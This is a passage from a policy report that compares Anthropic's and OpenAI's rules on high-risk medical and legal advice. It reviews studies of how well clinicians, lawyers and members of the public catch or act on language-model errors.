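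Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require the person reviewing a decision to be qualified, or the company using its model to tell the affected person about the AI. But Anthropic makes an exception for favourable decisions, and OpenAI does not. On a plain reading, an insurer that paid claims automatically would need a person to review the payments if it used OpenAI's model, but not if it used Claude. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.

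### When a consumer asks Claude or ChatGPT directly

Both policies govern what customers do with the models. It is less clear how they apply when a patient asks Anthropic's or OpenAI's own assistant about her pills.

Under OpenAI's current wording, the advice rule does not seem to restrict either the patient or OpenAI. The patient isn't building or offering a tool, and the advice is for herself. OpenAI does offer such a tool, but the policy sets conditions on other people's use of its services. The 2025 wording was less clear, since ChatGPT arguably provides tailored advice whenever it answers a question about someone's own case. OpenAI said publicly at the time that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

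Anthropic's wording is more puzzling. The company's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract with each person who uses Claude, and the policy counts those people as "users". Its high-risk requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Read literally, the policy requires a patient who asks Claude whether to skip a dose to have a qualified person review the answer before she sees it, and to tell herself that AI produced it.

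Anthropic can hardly mean that a patient who asks Claude for herself must have the answer reviewed. The duties make sense only if one party gives advice to another, and the 2023 and 2024 versions of the policy addressed the review duty to businesses. But if the duty doesn't fall on her, it doesn't fall on Anthropic either, because Anthropic is not a user of its own product, and so nobody has to review what Claude tells her. Anthropic knows that people ask Claude about medication doses, because its own researchers have studied such conversations (see section 1), but the policy still leaves open whether anyone must review the answers.

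A small company can therefore face a stricter rule than the company that made the model, as can also happen under US device rules (see section 3). If a start-up sells a blood-thinner app built on Claude, a professional has to approve each recommendation, while Claude may answer the same patient without that approval. Anthropic could defend the difference by saying that it trains Claude and can adjust how Claude answers, but cannot inspect every product others build. People may also trust a specialised app more. But the patient's risk from a wrong answer is the same. The difference in rules matters even more when the model maker sells specialised products itself, as OpenAI does in health (see section 9).

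### Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

Critics see these terms mainly as protection for the companies against lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said that OpenAI intended to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, argued that the terms make malpractice claims harder, because such claims require some kind of agreement to give legal advice.

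Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel was unsure that the wording would work as a defence, but he thought OpenAI might be able to countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, on the grounds that the user had broken the terms. He thought the policy would mostly hurt people who represent themselves in court, since they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg Government asked about its intent, but said it had not changed how its models behave. ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. FindLaw, a legal publisher, compared the arrangement to "a figurative nudge and a wink".

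The companies also have a legal reason for such terms. *OpenAI updates usage policies*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, links both companies' 2025 revisions to new laws in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee some uses of AI. A model maker whose customers ignored those laws could end up in court alongside them. Both this explanation and the critics' could be true, since a company can want its customers to obey the law and also want them to pay if they break it.

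OpenAI's new wording addresses part of the criticism. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own eviction no longer appears to break the advice rule, which should make it harder to countersue her. Responsibility now falls more clearly on businesses that sell advice, which can hire professionals and buy insurance. But these businesses still depend on a model that they cannot fix when it makes errors.

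### What is known about enforcement

Anthropic monitors how people use its products and can warn, limit, suspend or cut off a customer. Until November 2026 its policy provided for penalties if the company learned of a violation. Now it can act if it suspects one, as Rijo notes. A customer could therefore lose access before anyone has established that it broke the policy.

From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one in nine of those appealed. These totals cover bans for breaching the usage policy, the terms of service or regional restrictions, so they don't show how often Anthropic acts because a required reviewer is missing.

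The review requirement is probably hard to enforce. Anthropic may be able to detect that an app is giving tenants legal advice, but any review by a lawyer usually happens outside the conversation with Claude, where Anthropic cannot monitor it. Anthropic would have to ask the business behind the app for evidence or wait for a complaint.

OpenAI also monitors use and can withdraw access, and it lets customers appeal. Its policy contains no figures on enforcement.

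Other businesses may help enforce Anthropic's policy. Cornelißen warns developers that a client or their own legal department can now hold them to its explicit wording. Before signing a contract for a tool built on Claude, a hospital could ask who reviews the tool's output.

### The test questions under both policies

Anthropic's medical area explicitly includes stopping a medicine, so the question about stopping blood thinners is high-risk. The dentist who checks Claude's reply against the patient's history meets the review requirement. A company that sells an app to patients needs a qualified person to approve each answer, which could be hard to arrange when a patient asks the evening before an extraction.

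OpenAI's advice rule does not restrict the dentist, because she is not offering a tool to others. The app's maker must involve a licensed professional, though perhaps not in every answer. A patient who asks ChatGPT directly does not break the rule, and one who asks Claude directly probably doesn't break Anthropic's rules.

The policies differ more on the eviction question. Preparing a legal document for someone to file is high-risk under Anthropic's rules. The legal aid lawyer complies by correcting the draft and telling the tenant that AI helped produce it. A company whose app drafts the tenant's Answer needs its own qualified reviewer.

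Under OpenAI's rules, the app's maker needs a lawyer only if the help requires a licence. South Carolina's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that LegalZoom, which helped customers fill in legal forms with their own information, was not practising law without authorisation, according to Bloomberg Government. In a state that took the same view, an app might help tenants complete a form without a lawyer and still comply with OpenAI's advice rule.

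Even Anthropic's policy may not require a reviewer for some help with deadlines. A tool that adds ten days to the date the tenant received the summons applies a fixed rule. But someone first has to work out whether the paper is a summons or only the landlord's notice, and that takes judgment.

The tenant could also let an AI agent file the Answer for her. If nobody reads it first, she may break OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions, which now covers submissions. The rule does not require a lawyer, so she could presumably comply by reading the Answer herself, but she might not notice a missing defence.

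Neither set of rules covers the question about leaving a job. Anthropic's employment area covers what employers decide about workers, and a career coach does not need a licence. A company can therefore sell an app that advises people to resign without any reviewer, though an app built on Claude must tell users they are talking to an AI. The rules can start to apply later in the same conversation. If the employee asks whether she could sue over unpaid overtime, the answer may be legal advice, and if she asks whether her exhaustion is depression, the answer may be a diagnosis.

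## Does a professional's review catch the AI's mistakes?

Rules that are looser for professionally reviewed tools, such as the FDA's exemption, rely on the reviewer to catch the AI's errors. Researchers have run trials on doctors who use language models, and in some trials they deliberately gave the doctors wrong advice. The doctors caught a fair share of the errors but missed many, and in ordinary clinics they also ignored a lot of good advice.

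### A simple formula

Suppose an AI errs at rate e. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of the errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of the correct answers. The final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds. If the AI errs 5% of the time, and she catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers, the final error rate is 2% + 0.95%, or 2.95%. The table shows how this rate changes as she catches fewer errors, for that AI and for a more accurate one. All the numbers are illustrative, and f, the share of correct answers she wrongly overrides, stays at 1%.

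| Share of errors caught (c) | Final error rate if the AI errs 5% of the time | Final error rate if the AI errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.45% | 1.09% |
| 60% | 2.95% | 1.39% |
| 40% | 3.95% | 1.59% |
| 20% | 4.95% | 1.79% |
| 0% | 5.95% | 1.99% |

Review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. The reviewer has to catch more than 19% of the less accurate AI's errors, but more than 99% of the more accurate AI's, so every figure in the last column is worse than the 1% error rate that the more accurate AI achieves alone. As models improve, a reviewer who used to help can start to add more errors than she removes, unless she also becomes more careful about overriding.

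The formula counts every error the same, which can make review look worse than it is. A dentist who needlessly sends a patient to her physician before an extraction causes her an extra phone call, but catching a wrong instruction to stop a blood thinner may prevent a stroke. The formula also leaves out how often the professional would make mistakes without AI, which a clinic needs to know before it adopts a tool.

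### Clinicians with and without an AI check

The largest tests in real clinics come from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and comment on them. A green mark means no concerns. The clinician may open a yellow alert but must acknowledge a red one before continuing, and she makes every decision about the patient's care.

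With AI Consult, the clinician makes the plan and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual order of review. If she dismisses a bad alert, the patient gets the plan she would have chosen anyway. When an AI writes the first draft, the clinician has no plan of her own to fall back on, so good results from Penda don't show that doctors can safely check an AI's drafts.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered 57 clinicians with it and 49 without. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

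Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The raters were strict. These figures imply that they found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool and in about half of visits with it.

The effect on patients was less clear. In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. The raters saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was.

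The way Penda introduced the tool mattered a great deal. In the first month, clinicians got some training but little encouragement. They left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who never saw the alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and showed each clinician how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who never saw the alerts. A rule that lowers the tier whenever a clinician is present would have put the tool in the same tier before and after these changes.

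A randomised trial then measured how almost the same tool affected patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance.

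The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when clinicians had the tool. Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart problem in a child who "would have just gone home" without it. A child with a missed heart problem may not get noticeably worse within 14 days.

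Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians may have followed so few alerts partly because they received no extra incentives to act on them. The main problem at Penda was therefore that clinicians trusted the AI too little.

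The tool could also falsely reassure clinicians. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, raters found a treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a green mark for treatment. A clinician who takes green to mean "correct" would have no reason to recheck the treatment.

### When the advice is wrong

An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians opened with a button, gives rough real-world values for the formula. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. Clinicians wholly or partly adopted 58% of these recommendations, and harmful advice reached the final record in 4.6% of visits. That makes e 7.8% and c about 42%. In the same study, clinicians acted on only 22% of the helpful recommendations.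 Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

Clinicians may have seemed to prefer bad advice to good because of how the study counted those who changed nothing. When the researchers audited the most serious errors, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing after such an error would count as having followed harmful advice, even though doing the same after helpful advice would count as ignoring it. The 42% may therefore understate how often clinicians resist a bad new suggestion. But the omissions also point to a limit of review, since a clinician is unlikely to catch an AI's mistake when she has made the same one.

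Experiments with deliberate errors avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly which advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

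Doctors given the unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. The second group's averages include the three cases without deliberate errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got the diagnosis right in about 60% of the cases with bad advice.

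That is close to the 60% in the illustration above, but the measures differ slightly because some doctors may never have looked at the bad advice. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Errors also appeared in half the cases, far more often than a doctor would normally see them. This could make the result too pessimistic, because frequent errors mislead doctors more often, or too optimistic, because they give doctors more reason to be suspicious.

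An experiment on mammograms suggests that a tool's errors are harder to catch when it has a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The same thing could happen with any assistant that is usually right, though the experiment did not test a language model.

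Expertise helped in that experiment, and it seems to help with language models too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, who used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations made lay people more likely to trust the tool, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. This supports requiring the reviewer to be qualified, as Anthropic does, rather than accepting approval from anyone.

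### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have made similar mistakes with less excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and it produced several court decisions that did not exist. A second lawyer signed the filing without checking them. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Both lawyers were licensed and had the authority to change the filing, and looking up a case takes minutes.

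Courts have since penalised many other lawyers for filing invented citations. We can't tell from these cases what share of errors lawyers catch, because nobody counts the invented citations they remove before filing. But the cases show that professional duties and the threat of a fine are not always enough to make lawyers check. Mistakes in court filings are also easier to catch than mistakes in most legal work, because the other side has a reason to look for them. If a lawyer passes on a wrong deadline in a private letter to a tenant, the mistake may go unnoticed until the tenant has lost the case.

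### Making review better, and keeping it good

Better design can help reviewers find errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 advice that was deliberately wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings probably worked by showing doctors where to look. They would help less with an error that all the models share.

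The effort of correcting an error matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. On many review screens, approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written explanation. An employer who wants reviewers to catch mistakes should make rejecting about as easy as approving.

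Reviewers may also get worse over time if the AI does most of the work and they lose practice. The most discussed evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. Before clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

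A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in 5,013 procedures. Inexperienced doctors detected more polyps while they had the AI, but neither their performance nor that of experienced doctors changed significantly after it was removed. With only 13 doctors, the trial could have missed a modest decline.

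People who are still learning may be at greater risk. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. Such experiments don't establish lasting harm. But if a trainee dentist never works out a blood-thinner question for herself, she may be a poor reviewer later, even with the same licence as her older colleagues.

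Some results from Penda are evidence against a loss of skill. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the tool's first comment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed about the same among those who could not. They suggest that the tool was teaching clinicians to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger red comments. Overall, the evidence for loss of skill is too weak to justify stricter tiers now, but a regulator should not assume that a catch rate measured at launch will last.

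### Green's case against oversight rules

Before language models were in wide use, Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader case against relying on reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies on algorithms such as the risk scores that US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official be able to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

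Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. US judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In the formula, the police had a low c and the judges a high f. Green also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. That is a problem for the FDA's approach, which relies on showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation. However, in at least one more recent experiment, explanations helped doctors correct a language model's mistakes.

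Green argues that requiring ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes a flawed tool look safe. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than on the managers who bought the tool or the company that sold it. Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use scores if they may only accompany decisions that judges would reach anyway.

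Green proposes that an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green does not want to abolish human oversight or ban all government algorithms.

Defenders of review can argue that much of this evidence comes from badly designed review, and that people do better with enough time, the right information and the authority to say no. The EU AI Act's oversight duties rest on a similar idea. Some evidence supports this. Penda's clinicians responded to more alerts after coaching, and the doctors who saw traffic lights made better use of ChatGPT's advice. But the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had training, full authority and more than 12 minutes per case, though no sign of which recommendations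 to doubt, and the bad advice still misled them.

Green overstates his case if he means that review can't work, because even the misled doctors got most of the diagnoses right. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The evidence varies so much between settings that a company or agency should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors before it gets credit for their review. This test would make sense for language models as well as risk scores.

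### When review should lower the tier

The most useful evidence would be a measurement of how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests that researchers studying how reviewers' skills change could plant known errors in a recurring task. To qualify for a lower tier, companies could similarly add simulated cases containing wrong recommendations to the normal workload and count how many the reviewers correct. They should also include simulated cases with correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Utah knows how often physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI, but high agreement could mean either that the AI is accurate or that the physicians aren't looking closely, and planted errors would help show which. Companies would have to repeat the test after a major change to the model,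 and from time to time in case reviewers have lost skill or started to trust the tool too much.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI, which a dentist can get by talking to the patient and reading the guidance. The share of errors she has to catch depends on how much harm a missed one could do. No reviewer catches every error, so the company behind the tool should stay responsible for testing it, even in a lower tier. Otherwise the tier would create the problem Green describes, in which a professional takes the blame for errors she had little chance of finding.

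By these standards, the dentist's version of the blood-thinner question is a good candidate for a lower tier. She can check the recommendation against a short written rule and the patient's history, and the extraction is usually not urgent. The legal aid lawyer can check the deadline and the type of document against the court papers, if her caseload leaves her time to read them. The career coach is a poor candidate because there is no agreed right answer on whether a client should resign. Without one, nobody can plant an error or measure how often the coach would catch it, so there would be no evidence to justify the lower tier.

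## What happens when the public acts on a chatbot's advice

When a patient at home asks an assistant about her medicine, she has to do some of the work a professional would otherwise do. She decides which facts to mention, works out what the reply means for her, and acts on it. She can come to harm if the advice is wrong, if she misunderstands or ignores good advice, or if the assistant tells her what she wants to hear.

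These causes need different remedies. A model that knows more medicine should give less wrong advice, but it may not help a patient who leaves out an important symptom. It may not be any less flattering either, since people often like flattering answers.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people judge medical problems. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults to match the make-up of the UK population. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

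Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full scenarios.

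| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the right level of care, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants did much worse with the models than the models did alone. Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was no worse at choosing the level of care and clearly better at identifying conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

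### Where the conversations failed

Participants often didn't give the model enough information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. The first message was incomplete in 16, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

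The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often left it out of their answers. On average the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant conditions from the model's suggestions.

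A rough calculation suggests that better information from users would not have been enough. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and participants named one about half as often. If participants had described their symptoms well enough for the models to do as well as they did alone, but had still taken up only half of the good suggestions, they would have named a relevant condition in about 48% of cases, roughly the same as the control group without a model. The calculation is crude because some participants probably thought of the condition themselves.

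The usual model tests did not predict these problems. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used them got the scenario right. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with language models, which named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated participants' scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

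The experiment has two main limits. Participants acted out a written scenario for a small payment, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or pay more attention to the reply. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but they don't know whether those gains would carry over to real users. None of the newer studies below repeats their design with a 2026 model.

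In another randomised trial, described in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgently a case needed care before and after using a tool. ChatGPT made no difference to overall accuracy (54.8% before and 54.2% after), while Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. Most of Ada's advantage came from cases where the patient could safely stay at home. People recognised more of these after using Ada but fewer after using ChatGPT.

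When people in that trial were wrong at first and Ada's advice was correct, they switched to the right answer in only 37% of cases. When they were right at first and Ada was wrong, they kept their answer in 72% of cases. In terms of the formula in section 6, they resisted most of Ada's errors but also overrode a lot of its correct advice.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch in January 2026. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options for each version: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency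 department now. According to the study's log, it was running on GPT-5 mini.

In a result that made the news, ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies, each time recommending a doctor within 24–48 hours when the patient should have gone to hospital immediately. But the figure comes from 64 answers about only two medical problems. ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 asthma attacks and 5 of 32 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

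The researchers also tested four emergencies that were more obvious: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in all 128 answers. Across both sets, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. We can't tell from either percentage how often it would miss a real emergency, because both depend on which cases the researchers chose. The results suggest that it was worse at recognising emergencies that were still developing. In several asthma answers, it cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

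ChatGPT Health made the opposite mistake with mild problems, telling patients to see a doctor in 65% of answers about cases they could safely monitor at home. Its warnings about suicide were also erratic. In one scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. A banner with crisis resources appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory values and vital signs, but in none of the 16 that included them.

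OpenAI disputed the study's design. Spokesperson Brianna Bower called it "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Medical Economics reports that OpenAI also said it had built the product for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety. Ramaswamy and colleagues had instructed ChatGPT Health to choose an option even if it would normally ask for more information. They argue that a product that misses emergencies when given clear clinical information is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account.

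Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia. With the original prompt, the models missed 17% of the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies, all in the asthma case that gave only symptoms and history.

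The answer format strongly affected the results. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, the rate of missed emergencies rose to 50%, but every reply counted as a miss recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, the rate was 21%. The effect was reversed on a different asthma case, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

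OpenAI's objection to the format is therefore reasonable, and 52% is a poor estimate of how often its product misses emergencies. But missing the asthma attack seems to be a real weakness, since some newer models missed it too. OpenAI also needs evidence for its suggestion that conversation would help, because in the Oxford experiment models did worse in conversation than when given all the facts at once.

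Other tests of newer models found fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 112 psychiatric cases. The models missed 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of all their errors were too cautious. They received each case as a single message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained every relevant fact. Few people in a crisis would write such a message, so the test is little evidence of how the models would do with a short or confused one.

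Assistants can get more than urgency wrong. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated four chatbots' answers to 222 questions that patients might ask. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama 3. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates may well be lower now.

### Assistants that interview the patient

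Several studies have found benefits for patients, especially when the assistant leads the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that Google researchers built on the company's Gemini models. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information about the symptoms.

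The four versions that asked users for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation. An answer counted as accurate if the assistant's five suggested diagnoses included the one a health care provider had already given the user or later gave them. Accuracy did not clearly differ between versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn and versions that chose their own.

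SymptomAI also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations. Across 517 cases, its odds of having the right diagnosis among its five suggestions were about 2.6 times the clinicians'. The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage, because they normally ask their own questions and examine the patient. But it shows that the assistant could get the information it needed from ordinary people and use it well, which the models in the Oxford experiment often failed to do.

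Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list of diagnoses, so their study doesn't show whether users understood the suggestions or acted sensibly on them. Bean and colleagues scored what the person concluded. A good interview might supply the missing information, but users could still choose badly among the suggestions.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied a task with less potential for harm. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults used a chatbot in Google's health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a plain chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while others used the same model with instructions to ask about their situation, explain what to expect and help them choose questions for the doctor.

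| | Structured assistant | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Conversations that clinicians rated as comprehensive preparation | 67.2% | 50.6% |

Clinicians rated both versions as highly safe. Both used the same model, so the improvement came entirely from the instructions. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that either version works better than a printed list of questions. Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey, and few people answered the follow-up two weeks later, so there is little evidence on whether the appointments went better. Mistakes in this kind of advice are less dangerous because the patient is about to see a doctor.

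Language models may already be somewhat better than the public at judging urgency. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found accuracy of 58–76% for language models, 47–62% for laypeople and 11.5–90% for symptom-checking apps. Because the apps vary so much, Ada's good result doesn't mean that specialised apps are generally better. Kopka and colleagues advise judging each tool by its purpose and users rather than recommending or rejecting them all.

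### Do people follow personal advice?

Medical scenarios have answers that doctors can agree on, but people also ask assistants about work and relationships, where the right answer depends on what they want. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

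Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. The gap of 16 percentage points is a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the 75.6%, because many people apparently follow any reasonable suggestion, or say they did. The researchers could not check whether participants had actually done what they reported.

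People were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. The researchers had a language model grade the advice by how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how much time it would take. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice, a lower rate than for milder problems.

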